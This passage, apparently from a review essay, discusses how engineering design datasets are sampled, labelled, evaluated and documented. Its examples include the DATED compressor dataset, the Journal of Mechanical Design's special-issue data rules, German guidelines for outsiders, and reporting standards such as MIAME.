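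The guidelines recommend including a feature when in doubt, because users can ignore a column more easily than makers can add one later. This only works if users know which columns to ignore. The *MiDShip* paper (Bagazinski, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of ship structures, lists much the same four criteria. One of the dataset's 120 columns is the ship's draft, the depth of the hull below the waterline, which holds random values that affect neither the ship's geometry nor its labels. The paper explains this, but someone who saw only the table could easily take the column for a real input.

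Each design is then a list of *d* numbers, **x** = (*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>d</sub>*), one for each feature. If every feature has a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, the design space is

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{R}^d \mid x_i^{(L)} \le x_i \le x_i^{(U)},\ i = 1, \ldots, d\}$$

With two features this is a rectangle, and with three it is a box.

In engineering, one feature's limits often depend on another feature. Such limits rule out many nonsensical designs, but they also distort the sampling. In the compressor dataset, the impeller (the spinning wheel that drives the gas) has a radius of 5 to 250 mm, and its blade height at the outlet is 1.5% to 30% of that radius. The tallest possible blades are therefore 75 mm. Only the largest impellers can have blades over 60 mm, so if the radius and the percentage are both uniformly random, only about 2% of designs have them,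 although those heights make up a fifth of the range.

The number of designs needed to cover a space grows very quickly with the number of features. A grid with three values for each of 13 features already has

$$3^{13} = 1{,}594{,}323$$

points. The compressors have 21 features, for which the same coarse grid would need about 10.5 billion points, so even 22 million samples amount to only 0.2% of it. Dataset makers therefore have to choose between covering the whole space thinly and covering the most interesting parts densely. The cost of labelling usually sets the limit.

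### Six ways to sample designs

| Method | How it chooses designs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws each feature from a probability distribution | Can leave gaps and produce many unusable designs |
| Space-filling sampling | Spreads a fixed number of designs evenly through the space | Adding designs later can spoil the even spread |
| Data-driven sampling | Picks a varied subset of existing designs | Can inherit their bias |
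| Active learning | Trains a model along the way and uses it to choose the next designs to simulate | Needs extra computation |
| Data augmentation | Makes slightly altered copies of existing designs | Needs knowledge of the field to choose sensible alterations |
| Latent-space sampling | Draws from a compressed description of designs that a generative model has learned | Someone has to train a suitable model first |

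Random sampling is fast and common, but the choice of distribution matters. If every pressure from 1 to 1,000 kPa is equally likely, fewer than 1% of the samples will be below 10 kPa. Sampling the logarithm of the pressure uniformly would put a third of them there.

The Sobol sequence is a popular space-filling method that places points evenly without needing a full grid. *BIKED++* (2024) used one to generate about 17 million bicycles, limiting each parameter to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the original BIKED collection. The new bicycles therefore stay within the range of the old ones but don't reproduce their typical combinations of features, so a model trained on BIKED++ is trained on many designs that nobody would have drawn.

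Data-driven sampling can aim for variety in both design and performance. One method starts with a table *L*<sub>1</sub> of how similar the designs are to one another and a table *L*<sub>2</sub> of how similarly they perform. It blends them with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$L = (1-w)L_1 + wL_2$$

A program then favours sets of designs with low similarity in the blended table. Active learning is particularly useful when much of the design space is unusable, because it can find the boundary of the usable part and run most of its simulations there.

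### Labelling the designs

Picard and colleagues recommend including as many labels as practical, since this makes a dataset useful for more tasks. The maker has to consider how detailed the features are, how accurate the labels need to be and which solvers are available. If an accurate solver is too slow to run on every design, a program can select the designs that warrant it and run the rest on a faster solver. Makers can also use a substitute label, such as a ranking of designs instead of their exact performance.

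These methods save computing time, but users then need a column that identifies the solver behind each row, as they do with merged datasets. The guidelines also tell makers to label errors properly and check for unlikely values, such as a negative weight or an efficiency above 1.

### Measuring diversity and realism

A diverse dataset extends across the space and has evenly spaced designs. Makers can measure its extent by the volume of the smallest box that contains every design, but most of the box is empty if the designs lie along a diagonal. A convex hull, which wraps tightly around the outermost designs, gives a better estimate. Makers check the spacing by comparing the distances between neighbouring designs.

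Many of these checks require a measure of similarity. One option that Picard and colleagues give is

$$S(i,j) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(i,j)^2\right)$$

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between designs *i* and *j*. Identical designs have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Similarity depends heavily on the units of the features. If *d* is in millimetres, two compressors that differ only by 10 mm in impeller radius have a similarity of practically 0. Two that differ only in inlet Mach number (the speed of the incoming gas relative to the speed of sound), with one at each end of the permitted range, have a similarity of 0.81. If every feature runs from 0 to 1 instead, the similarities become 0.999 and 0.61, which is much more sensible. A diversity score therefore means little unless its makers state how they scaled the features.

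Realism can mean that a dataset has the same mix of designs as the real world, or only that its designs are close to real ones. Three years after the guidelines, Bagazinski, Picard and Ahmed (2026), in *GenPFN*, used a formula for closeness to judge programs that generate designs. For a generated set *G* and a reference set *V*, the distance is

$$D(G,V) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\min_{v \in V}\lVert g - v\rVert$$

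This is the average distance from each generated design to the nearest reference design, so a low value means good realism. Swapping *G* and *V* gives coverage, which measures how well the generated designs reach all parts of the reference set. For diversity, Bagazinski and colleagues use the average distance from each generated design to its nearest neighbour in the same set.

A generator can score high on diversity while producing almost no valid designs. On a ship-hull problem with 44 parameters, hulls from CTGAN, a standard generator, had a diversity score of 2.055, compared with 0.2245 for hulls from GenPFN. But fewer than 0.01% of the CTGAN hulls met the design constraints, compared with 91.5% of the GenPFN hulls. A generated hull could also have a low realism distance without resembling any ship that has been built, because the reference designs in that study only had to satisfy the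 constraints.

The final check in the DATED guidelines is to train models on the data and test them. Picard and colleagues recommend several test sets, because a random split only shows how well a model does on designs like those it was trained on. An engineer who uses a surrogate model to search for the best design will soon apply it almost entirely to high-performing designs, so one test set should consist of those. Others could contain designs close to real ones, designs at the edge of the design space, or designs chosen for variety in shape or performance.

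### The compressor dataset

A centrifugal compressor raises the pressure of a gas by flinging it outwards from a spinning impeller. Picard and colleagues simulated these compressors with a mean-line model, which follows the average flow through the machine instead of computing the flow at every point. The model takes less than a second per design.

Sixteen of the 21 features describe the compressor's geometry, and the other five describe its operating conditions, including which of eight gases it compresses. One feature is redundant because the number of splitter blades (short blades between the main ones) depends entirely on the number of main blades. The list is therefore slightly less compact than the guidelines recommend.

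The three labels for each design are its efficiency, its pressure ratio (outlet pressure divided by inlet pressure) and whether it works. A design counts as non-working if the gas condenses into liquid, the flow chokes (it can't go any faster) or the compressor surges (the flow becomes unstable and may reverse).

The team also collected 14 real compressor designs from published work and generated the samples in three batches:

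| Batch | Samples | Method | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19 million | Draws from the full ranges | About 8% |
| Narrowed random | 1 million | The same, with two features restricted | 44% |
| Augmented | 2 million | Small random changes to the 14 real designs | Not stated |

The team restricted two features, keeping the inlet Mach number between 0.15 and 0.25 and the Mach number at the impeller tip between 0.35 and 0.7. A plot of the first batch had shown that working compressors were most common in those ranges. The narrowed batch yielded about 440,000 working designs from a million simulations. Finding as many by sampling the full ranges would have taken about 5.5 million simulations.

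However, the narrowed range covers only about 2% of the full range of the two Mach numbers. If 44% of the first batch's designs in that range also worked, they would account for only about 12% of all the working designs in that batch. A user who trained a model only on the narrowed batch would save a lot of computing time but miss most of the conditions under which compressors work.

The same batch of random designs also supports the paper's conclusion that variety in design doesn't guarantee variety in performance. Picard and colleagues compared three sets of 50 designs: one chosen at random, one chosen for varied geometry and operating conditions, and one chosen for varied performance. Neither of the last two sets was well spread by the other's standard. This makes sense when most of the design space is unusable, because very different compressors can all fail.

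### Placeholder values

In the first batch, about 17.5 million rows contain an efficiency of 0 and a pressure ratio of 1, the placeholder values for non-working compressors. Picard and colleagues warn that a model trained on the whole dataset to predict performance will do badly.

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect. A table has 25 compressors, and two of them work, the same 8% as in the first batch. The two working compressors have efficiencies of 0.70 and 0.80 and pressure ratios of 2 and 3.

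| Rows | Average efficiency | Average pressure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 working compressors | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| The 23 placeholder rows | 0 | 1 |
| All 25 rows | 0.06 | 1.12 |

A model that predicted an efficiency of 0 for every compressor would have an average error of only 0.06 over the whole table, but 0.75 on the two working compressors. A more flexible model might do better but still make errors near the boundary between working and non-working designs. Halfway between a design with a real efficiency of 0.76 and one with a placeholder of 0, it might predict 0.38, which describes neither compressor.

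The usual sanity checks wouldn't catch this mistake. The guidelines recommend checking that efficiencies are between 0 and 1, and 0 passes. A pressure ratio of 1 also looks plausible, because it describes a machine that doesn't compress the gas. Users have to know that the other two labels are meaningful only when the third label marks the compressor as working. They can then train one model on all the rows to predict which designs work, and another on the working rows to predict how well they perform.

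*BIKED++* also rejected about 92% of its random designs, mostly for gross faults such as intersecting frame tubes, but it removed them from the dataset and published the remaining 1.4 million. This prevents users from mistaking a placeholder for a result, but it leaves too few bad bicycles to train a model to recognise them from this dataset alone. Keeping the failures is more useful if the documentation explains them, but riskier without that explanation.

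### Results with more data and different mixtures

Picard and colleagues trained models to predict whether a compressor works, using AutoGluon, a program that trains several kinds of model and combines them. They made three test sets, each with equal numbers of working and non-working designs:

| Test set | Samples | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 150,000 | Designs from the random batches |
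| Real | 40,000 | Altered copies of the 14 real designs |
| Specialised | 40,000 | Real designs under many operating conditions, keeping only cases near the boundary between working and non-working |

They scored the models with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* (true positives) is the number of working designs the model identifies, *FP* (false positives) is the number of non-working designs it accepts, and *FN* (false negatives) is the number of working designs it misses. A perfect model scores 1.

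The team studied the effect of dataset size by training models on between 100 and a million random samples, with ten models for each size. Scores were low and erratic below 10,000 samples, but most models scored above 0.6 from that size up. Models trained on a million samples did very well on the uniform test set but were still clearly weaker on the specialised one. Adding random data is a poor way to teach a model an exact boundary, because few random designs lie close to it.

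The team then compared training data from the random batches, from the augmented batch, and from a mixture of 70% random and 30% augmented samples, with 100,000 or a million samples in total. The mixture did almost as well on the uniform test set as purely random data, and almost as well on the real test set as purely augmented data. It also did slightly better than random data on the specialised test set. Training on a million augmented samples gave a lower score on the uniform test set than training on smaller augmented sets. Picard and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely.

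Apart from the 0.6, the scores appear only in graphs. A score of 0.6 is unimpressive because half the compressors in each test set work, so a program that called every design "working" would score 0.67.

The equal split also makes the models look better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose a model identifies 90% of working designs and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. On 1,000 designs of each kind, its F1 score is 0.90. If an engineer used it to screen 2,000 random designs, of which 160 work, it would identify 144 of those and wrongly accept 184 others. More than half of the designs it accepted wouldn't work, and its F1 score would be 0.59.

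### How real is the "real" test set?

The mixture's good result on the real test set is the main evidence for including realistic designs in training data. But the test set consists of copies of the same 14 compressors that the augmented training samples come from. The team removed the test samples from the training data, but not other copies of the same designs. A mixture of a million samples contains 300,000 augmented ones, or about 21,000 for each real compressor if they are split equally.

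The copies are also very similar, because the team made them by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1% of each feature's range. On features scaled from 0 to 1, two copies of one compressor are typically about 29 times closer together than two random designs. A model can therefore do well by learning which variants of those 14 compressors work. The team could have checked whether the model handles unfamiliar compressors by keeping every copy of, say, four compressors out of the training data and testing it on those.

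The test also can't show whether the solver is right, because the same solver labelled the training and test data. If it underestimated when a certain kind of impeller surges, a model could learn that error and still get a perfect score. "Real" refers to where the geometry came from, and none of the test labels are measurements.

The solver is a version of a model that Jürg Schiffmann and Daniel Favrat published in 2010 and checked against experiments. Mounier, Picard and Schiffmann also used it in *Data-Driven Predesign Tool for Small-Scale Centrifugal Compressor in Refrigeration*, where they call it "experimentally validated". But that work concerned small compressors for heat pumps and refrigeration, so it is weak evidence that the solver is accurate for the much larger impellers in the dataset, which measure up to half a metre across.

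Mean-line models also rely on formulas for energy losses. According to *Data-Driven Radial Compressor Design Space Mapping*, these formulas need calibration before their predictions are useful. That project instead ran three-dimensional CFD on 1,794 compressors. The DATED compressor dataset has about 12,000 times as many designs, but uses much simpler physics. Running a few hundred of its designs through CFD, or comparing some with published measurements, would show where its labels are reliable.

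The experiment's other conclusions hold even if the solver is inaccurate and some labels are wrong. A model can score well on one test set and worse on another, and most random designs can fall in an unusable region. But these results come from one machine and one prediction task. Nobody compared this dataset with one made without the guidelines, so the guidelines remain expert advice with a worked example.

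### What a datasheet should record

Picard and colleagues put documentation outside the scope of their paper. They tell researchers to document and share their datasets properly, and cite "Datasheets for Datasets" by Gebru and colleagues as an example of how to do it. Their own experiment shows how much a datasheet for simulated designs would have to cover:

| Choice | What to record | Why users need it |
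|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Every limit, including those that depend on other features, and the two geometrical values that never vary | A model can't learn the effect of surface roughness if it is the same in every row |
| Sampling | The batch each row came from, and the full formula for any unusual distribution | The paper gives a "power distribution" with α = 5 for inlet pressure, but not which end of the range it favours |
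| Real designs | The source of all 14, and the original behind each altered copy | Users can keep all copies of one compressor on the same side of a split |
| Solver | Its version, loss formulas and settings, and the compressors used to validate it | Users can judge which labels to trust |
| Failures | The placeholder values and, if possible, the cause of each failure | An engineer would deal with condensation differently from surge |
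| Test sets | The exact rows, and the definition of "near" the boundary | Scores on different test sets are not comparable |
| Exclusions | The number of samples removed, and the reason | The augmented batch shrank from 2 million generated samples to 1.37 million in the final set |

The paper already contains much of this, including the ranges, the placeholder values and references for the real designs. It doesn't explain the missing augmented samples, and the 40,000 that went into the real test set account for only a small part of the gap. A datasheet stored with the data would also help people who download the table without reading the paper.

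Whether users learn where to find the data depends on which page they read. The solver is available as a free package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Its description on the *RadComp* page there reads that the dataset "will be uploaded soon", but a copy of the project's GitHub page for *RadComp* directs users to the research archive Zenodo. Someone who found only the PyPI page could reasonably conclude that the data was never released.

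### Later uses of the guidelines

Later work has taken up only parts of the guidelines. Picard and Ahmed (2024), in *Fast and Accurate Zero-Training Classification for Tabular Engineering Data*, also predicted which designs are acceptable, but for engineers who can't run a million simulations. They tested TabPFN, a model that other researchers had trained once on more than nine million artificial tables. It needs no further training, only some labelled designs to compare with the new ones. Across eight engineering problems, it was on average faster and more accurate than seven alternatives. The compressor data were not among the eight, so the study doesn't show how many of the 22 million samples an engineer could have done without.

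Bagazinski and colleagues cite the guidelines on the resources that simulations require, which often limit engineers to 10 to 1,000 evaluated designs. Their program GenPFN extends augmentation. It starts between two designs that meet the requirements, adds small random changes, and uses TabPFN to steer the result towards designs likely to succeed. A solver or another exact check evaluates each proposal. In a study of ship sterns, 99.3% of the proposals left enough room for a propeller, compared with 1.4% of randomly sampled designs. The program thus automates what the DATED team did by hand when it narrowed the range of Mach numbers.

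Adding GenPFN's designs to the training data reduced the average squared error of performance predictions by 62.1%. Some of that gain must come from having more simulated designs, because the baseline models were trained on the original small set.

Bagazinski and colleagues faced a more extreme version of the compressor problem in MiDShip. None of their 6,020 random ship structures satisfied all 25 design rules they checked. They altered the more promising ones to fix their faults, usually making two versions of each, and 79.4% of the altered ships passed. They warn that the altered ships and the random ones are not independent samples. A random split could put one version of a ship in the training data and the other in the test data, as happened with the copies of the 14 compressors. Unlike the DATED paper, the MiDShip paper includes a datasheet, and the warning appears there too.

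## Engineering and science: journal rules, guidelines and obstacles

The DATED guidelines leave documentation to others. An obvious way to make engineers document their data is for a journal to require it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes the Journal of Mechanical Design, one of the main journals on engineering design. On 14 February 2024, the journal called for papers for a special issue on datasets (Journal of Mechanical Design, 2024). Two of the issue's ten guest editors, Faez Ahmed and Cyril Picard, had written the DATED guidelines with Jürg Schiffmann the year before.

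### What the journal required

The special issue was open to full research papers and technical briefs. Research papers had to present a data-driven method and release the data behind it. Briefs could describe a dataset without a new method, as long as they discussed in detail how designers could use the data.

Under the rules in the Journal of Mechanical Design's *Special Issue* call, every paper needed a separate section on the data. Another section, near the acknowledgments, had to cover ownership, permissions and any earlier use of the data. These requirements overlap with the datasheet's questions, but neither list contains the other:

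| Subject | Special issue | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the data are useful for engineering design research | Why the makers created the dataset, for whom, and who paid |
| Contents | A description, and a justification of the dataset's size | Detailed questions, including missing values, errors and duplicates |
| Collection and processing | A description of how the authors collected, generated and preprocessed the data | Separate questions on sampling, validation, dates, staff and software |
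| Splits | No requirement | Recommended splits and the reasons for them |
| Uses | Examples or discussion of uses in design | Past and possible uses, and uses to avoid |
| Rights | Ownership, permissions, licence terms and, where relevant, consent | Much the same, plus export controls |
| FAIR principles | An account of how the dataset meets them | No direct question |
| Access | Anonymous access for reviewers, and public release by the time the paper appears online | How and when the makers will distribute the data |
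| Maintenance | Public availability for at least ten years after acceptance | Who maintains the data, lists errors and supports old versions |

The journal is stricter about data access than datasheets are. Authors in the special issue had to publish their data, whereas a datasheet is complete even if the dataset's makers answer that they won't release the data at all. Reviewers were also supposed to assess the data's integrity and size and how well the data met the FAIR principles. The automatic checks at NeurIPS, by contrast, cover only the form of the metadata.

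The datasheet reveals a dataset's weaknesses better than the journal's requirements do. An author could meet all of those requirements without listing known errors or warning against any use. For a surrogate model, the most useful warning is often the range of designs outside which its predictions are unreliable, but the journal's requirements don't include it.

The rules also do not mention the solver, the mesh or the convergence criterion, although many of the datasets the journal hoped to attract were simulations. As with a datasheet, authors could submit a vague answer unless a reviewer asked for more. Reviewers for a mechanical engineering journal are more likely to notice the missing details than reviewers at a machine-learning conference, though.

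It is hard to guarantee that a dataset will stay online for ten years, and the hosting rules make it harder. Authors could use an archive such as Zenodo, which gives each dataset a permanent identifier, but they could also use GitHub or, if necessary, Dropbox or Google Drive. The owner of a Dropbox folder can delete it by accident or stop paying for the account. The call sets no penalty if a link stops working in the fourth year, and the journal has little hold over authors once their paper is published.

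The journal planned to publish the issue on 1 March 2025. Bank and Herber report that the guest editors' editorial describes the shortage of public, high-quality datasets as a prominent obstacle to machine learning in engineering design research. The journal followed the issue with an online seminar in July, where authors presented findings from selected papers. The Journal of Mechanical Design announced the seminar in its *JMD 13th Webinar* notice.

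Authors who had already written a datasheet could have reused most of it for the data section, adding an account of the FAIR principles and a justification of the dataset's size. But the call doesn't ask for a datasheet or recommend another template.

### Making engineering data usable by outsiders

The journal's rules mostly serve other engineers. A German group was more concerned with people who know machine learning but not mechanics. The group is part of "Daring More Intelligence", a German Research Foundation programme that develops AI assistants for designing machines. In 2025 they published guidelines based on nine research projects, with seven examples of data or code they had released. They expect engineers to find datasheets natural because the idea came from the datasheets for electronic components, but their advice is more about working code and demonstrations than about forms.

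They identify four challenges: interpretability, complexity, generalizability and evaluation.

Interpretability is a problem because engineering data are rarely clear without explanation. Anyone can recognize a frog in a picture, but a file describing a bent beam is a list of numbers for the small elements into which a solver has divided the beam. If another engineer chose elements of a different shape and numbered them in a different order, the two files would look unrelated even though both beams bend the same way. Measurements have a similar problem, because sensors can be placed at different points on the same object and may filter out noise before anyone sees the signal.

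Good metadata solve only part of this problem. The group therefore recommends publishing a short program that loads the data and displays them in an intuitive form, such as an animation of the moving machine instead of line plots. A notebook that runs in a web browser is better still, since users don't have to install anything. Some universities also employ data stewards, specialists who help researchers prepare and publish data.

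One team tested whether an outsider could use its dataset, which describes metal plates with indentations. Well-placed indentations can reduce vibration and therefore noise, and a model has to predict how strongly each plate vibrates at different frequencies. The team avoided specialist terms where it could and organised its code by machine-learning conventions. It then asked a researcher from a different institute, who had no prior knowledge of the project, to download and plot the data, which took 10 to 15 minutes.

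The test involved only one person, and loading a file is much easier than understanding it. The researcher could have produced the plots without learning which materials or frequencies the data cover. The test was still worth doing because it took almost no effort and would have exposed a missing file or an undocumented software package. Members of the programme concluded from their own experience that researchers routinely underestimate how long other people need to get started with their data.

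The right level of complexity is hard to judge because engineering journals tend to prefer complicated problems, while newcomers need one that can be explained in a page or two. The group advises authors to choose their audience first and then explain what harder problem the simple one could lead to.

One of the seven examples contains data from a motor driving a four-bar linkage, a common mechanism of hinged rods, as it stirs a thick liquid. The data are plain text files that any programming language can read. Although the machine is simple, it can provide a demanding test because the data include measurement noise, the effects of small manufacturing errors and the unpredictable drag of the liquid, all of which theoretical work often ignores.

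Showing generalizability means persuading readers that a narrow problem has wider uses. The group suggests describing a task by its mathematical properties as well as its application. For example, one dataset simulates a one-legged hopping robot, whose velocity changes suddenly whenever its foot hits the ground. Few people need to predict its motion, but a method that handles these changes might also work for robots that walk or pick up objects.

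This advice could tempt authors to oversell their data, but a paper on a dataset of water turbines states that its results don't carry over to other types of turbine. In a datasheet, this statement would belong under uses to avoid, which dataset makers rarely supply.

### When a design has no correct answer

Evaluation is the challenge most specific to engineering design. A benchmark such as MNIST includes a label for the digit in each picture, so scoring a model means comparing its answers with those labels. Design tasks usually have no such labels. If the task is to find a better turbine blade, nobody knows what the best blade looks like, and a good new blade won't be in the dataset.

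Often it isn't even clear what "best" means. The turbine designers wanted high efficiency and little cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles that can damage the blades. This example uses invented numbers:

| Blade | Efficiency | Volume of vapour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 4 cm³ |
| B | 91% | 1 cm³ |
| C | 90% | 2 cm³ |

Blade B is better than blade C in both respects, so nobody should choose C. Blade A is more efficient than B but produces more vapour, and the right choice between them depends on how much the operator cares about wear. Engineers express this with the idea of dominance. If every objective *f<sub>i</sub>* is written so that a lower value is better, design *a* dominates design *b* when

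$$f_i(a) \le f_i(b)\ \text{for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad f_j(a) < f_j(b)\ \text{for at least one } j$$

The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of A and B. Benchmark makers who want a single ranking for such a task must add a rule, such as a maximum volume of vapour or a weight for each objective. Two benchmarks with the same data but different weights could rank the same methods differently.

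The makers also have to publish an evaluator, a program that calculates the performance of any design a user proposes. Without it, outsiders can train a model on the data but can't evaluate the designs it generates. Each new turbine blade, for example, needs a CFD simulation for every operating condition of interest. Installing the solver can be a greater obstacle than paying for the computing time, because getting it to run may require an expert.

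The group recommends running the evaluator on a server to which users upload their designs, unless it is small enough for its makers to distribute with the data. Engineers then have to set up the software only once, and the server scores every design with the same solver and settings. Codabench, an open-source platform for machine-learning competitions, already supports this kind of evaluation. Computer scientists often use such servers to keep the test data secret so that nobody can tune a model to them. But somebody has to pay for the server and maintain it. If it closes, nobody can use the benchmark to score new designs, even though all the data are still available.

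The simplest evaluator among the seven examples is an equation. The Duffing oscillator is a standard model of a vibrating system with a spring that doesn't obey the usual linear law:

$$\ddot{q} + c\,\dot{q} + k\,q + \beta q^3 = f\cos(\omega t)$$

Here *q* is the position, each dot denotes a rate of change over time, *c* sets the damping, *k* and β describe the spring, and the right-hand side is an outside force of strength *f* and frequency ω. The training data contain the motion for just two strengths, 0.46 and 0.49, and it is regular at both. The model must predict the motion for strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, and the motion becomes chaotic in parts of that range.

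Anyone with a laptop can solve this equation and check a prediction. The scoring rule still needs some thought, because a tiny initial error soon grows large in chaotic motion. A model could capture the oscillator's behaviour well and still be wrong about its exact position a minute later. The benchmark therefore compares general features of the motion, including its average and amplitude, as well as the details over a short period.

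However, the Duffing example and most of the others test prediction. Users can score a prediction against data held back from training, which avoids the hardest part of the evaluation problem. For the vibrating plates, the recommended scores measure how accurately a model predicts a plate's vibrations, not whether it can design a quieter plate.

Two teams provided tools for evaluating new designs. One, which studied the crumpling metal boxes behind a car's bumper, published a script for generating more crash data, but running it requires a licence for Abaqus, a commercial solver. The turbine team released its design software in a container that includes the other programs the software needs. Users still have to supply the computing power for the CFD simulations.

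A surrogate model would need much less compute than the real solver to evaluate designs, but relying on it alone is risky. A program that searches for high scores will tend to find designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. The German group warns that learned simulators may be arbitrarily unreliable for radically new designs, which are the ones engineers most want to test. A sensible compromise would be to search with the surrogate and then run the real solver on the few designs that score best.

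### The case for engineering's own customs

Computer scientists often release data and code with their papers, review one another's work in the open and publish quickly. They tend to judge a method by its score on known benchmarks. The German group adopted several of these habits but argues that engineers shouldn't copy them all. Engineering research still combines data with models derived from physical laws, with mathematical analysis and sometimes with proofs. The customs of this work may still be valuable when researchers add machine learning to it.

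The argument is brief and tentative, and the group doesn't specify which old customs to keep, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. A benchmark score describes a method's performance on one set of test cases, while an analysis based on physical laws can explain why the method works and predict when it will fail. A researcher who only wanted a higher benchmark score would have little reason to do that analysis.

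Engineers and machine-learning researchers can also mean different things by "benchmark". In classical dynamics, it can mean a problem with an accepted solution that every correct simulator should reproduce. A machine-learning benchmark for design represents a type of problem and may have no accepted solution. An engineer who expects one could mistake the top-scoring result for the correct answer.

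The group's strongest argument for change rests on engineering's own standard of reproducibility, not on the example of computer science. With a traditional method, readers could program the equations and test them on a problem with a known solution, and the input data were separate from the method. A learned model's behaviour depends on its training examples, so a paper that describes the algorithm but withholds the data describes only part of the method. To meet the standard, researchers should publish the data as well as the algorithm.

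Adopting another field's tools can also be risky. Six of the seven examples were listed on Papers with Code, the catalogue that Koch and colleagues used to study dataset reuse, and the group recommended it as a way to reach machine-learning researchers. Meta closed the catalogue in July 2025. The data were safe because the teams had put them in university archives or on GitHub, but outsiders lost one of the main ways to find them.

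In both fields, career incentives give researchers a reason to hold back data until they have a paper to go with it. An archived dataset can have its own permanent identifier, and other researchers can cite it. But those citations often don't count toward the h-index, a common measure of a researcher's standing, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the person's papers have at least *h* citations each. Since papers usually present a working solution, data for unsolved problems may never be published, even though those problems would make more interesting benchmarks.

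The technical briefs in the Journal of Mechanical Design are a partial remedy, because researchers get the usual credit for a journal paper without having to invent a method first. Reviewing is harder to fix. To check a dataset properly, a reviewer has to download it and see whether the code runs on a computer that hasn't been set up for it. Editors already struggle to find people willing to read papers, and the German group wonders whether enough reviewers would do this extra work. The group suggests asking colleagues to try the data before submission and to report how long it took.

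### Secrecy and missing kinds of data

Better documentation can't help with data that nobody releases. Xie, Sun and Zhao (2025) review published research in *On the Data Quality and Imbalance in Machine Learning-based Design and Manufacturing* and describe data as the factor that now limits machine learning in industry. Academic researchers generally gain from sharing their data, but a company may lose an advantage over its competitors by sharing its own.

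The special issue made little allowance for this. Authors could restrict access if an ethical protocol required it, for instance to protect study participants, but the rules contain no similar exception for trade secrets. That was reasonable for an issue meant to increase the supply of public data, but a university team working with a manufacturer had to get permission to publish the designs or submit its work elsewhere. A less detailed public version might sometimes be possible, though removing the confidential parameters could also remove the ones that determine performance.

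The amount of public data also varies with the stage of a product's life. Bank and Herber designed a searchable map of engineering datasets that classifies each one by field, life-cycle stage, data type and file format. Their survey found very little public data from the start of a project, when engineers write requirements, compare concepts and choose a system's overall structure. It found almost none from the end, when owners dismantle products and recover materials.

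Early design data are scarce partly because they can be commercially sensitive. A competitor can buy a finished car and take it apart, but a list of the concepts a company rejected, with its reasons, could reveal what it plans to do next. Many early decisions are also made in meetings and sketches that nobody turns into a table. The special issue tried to fill some of these gaps by inviting logs of designers' actions, records of teams generating ideas and data on customers' preferences.

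Some areas are much better supplied with data, including materials science, self-driving cars and the maintenance of rotating machinery. In several cases, the data came from an organisation with no product to protect. NASA created its simulated engine data because the lack of shared datasets was holding back research on predicting failures. The US National Bridge Inventory exists because the government requires it. Simulation is a less obvious solution for early design, since a solver can calculate a wing's drag but can't reproduce how engineers debate which wing to build.

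The evidence for these gaps is mostly qualitative. Bank and Herber rely on a selected catalogue and on earlier publications, including the special issue's editorial, and don't count the datasets available for each stage. Their working prototype lists key publications for each dataset, but its network diagram doesn't yet include papers, so users can't follow links in it from a paper to the datasets it cites. The full design would also link derived datasets to the datasets they came from, which would help with lost provenance.

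In December 2025, OpenConstruction, an online catalogue for the construction field, listed 94 open datasets, according to *Toward Open Science in the AEC Community* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ground-level photographs appear in 64 of them, whereas only nine contain three-dimensional scans and eight contain synthetic data. Photographs of a building site are easy to take but of little use to an architect who wants to compare the energy use of two floor plans.

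The site's curators extract information from each dataset's documentation and rewrite it by hand in a standard form, with a licence, a link and the relevant project phase. This makes datasets easier to compare, but the site doesn't store the data, so a dataset can still disappear if its makers take it down. The catalogue also can't be used to estimate how much construction data is secret or undocumented, because Xiong and colleagues searched only for open datasets with accompanying documents. They attribute the wider shortage partly to the way the industry works, since people on a building project concentrate on coordinating the current job and few have time to prepare its data for others to use.

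Even researchers who want to share data may not know how to follow general advice. Life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, depends heavily on data from many suppliers. Bank and Herber cite a 2024 assessment by Ghose, which found that researchers in the field were increasingly aware of FAIR data but rarely put the specific guidelines into practice.

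One likely reason is that each field has to work out the details of FAIR for itself. In life-cycle assessment, "detailed provenance" could mean the name of a steel supplier, or the furnace temperature, the source of the electricity and the year of measurement. An engineer writing an account of FAIR for a journal faces the same uncertainty and could easily write a paragraph that sounds right but commits the authors to very little.

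### Fields with older reporting standards

Biologists dealt with a similar problem in 2001 by agreeing on a list for one kind of experiment. A microarray is a small slide that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The standard known as MIAME, short for Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment, covers six things:

- the raw data from each slide;
- the processed data behind the conclusions;
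- the samples and the conditions under which the biologists tested them;
- the design of the experiment, including which slides belong to which samples;
- the genes or sequences on the slide;
- the laboratory and data-processing methods.

MIAME covers much less than a datasheet but is stricter about what it covers. It requires the raw data themselves, whereas a datasheet only has to state whether the makers kept them. Leading journals soon made compliance with MIAME a condition of publication, and authors could deposit the files in public databases.

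In 2009, John Ioannidis and colleagues reported that they had tried to repeat analyses from 18 microarray papers in *Nature Genetics*, a journal that required authors to deposit their data. They reproduced two in principle and six partly, but failed with the other ten, mainly because data were unavailable. Many of the discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or the processing. A precise standard backed by a journal was evidently not enough without someone to check each submission.

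Engineers could write a comparable list for simulated designs, covering the geometry files, the solver and its settings, and the failed runs. The list would be short, and most of its items are already in the files an engineer needs to run the simulation. Agreeing on one list might be harder than in microarray biology, because a list that suits airflow around a car wouldn't suit a crash test or a gearbox.

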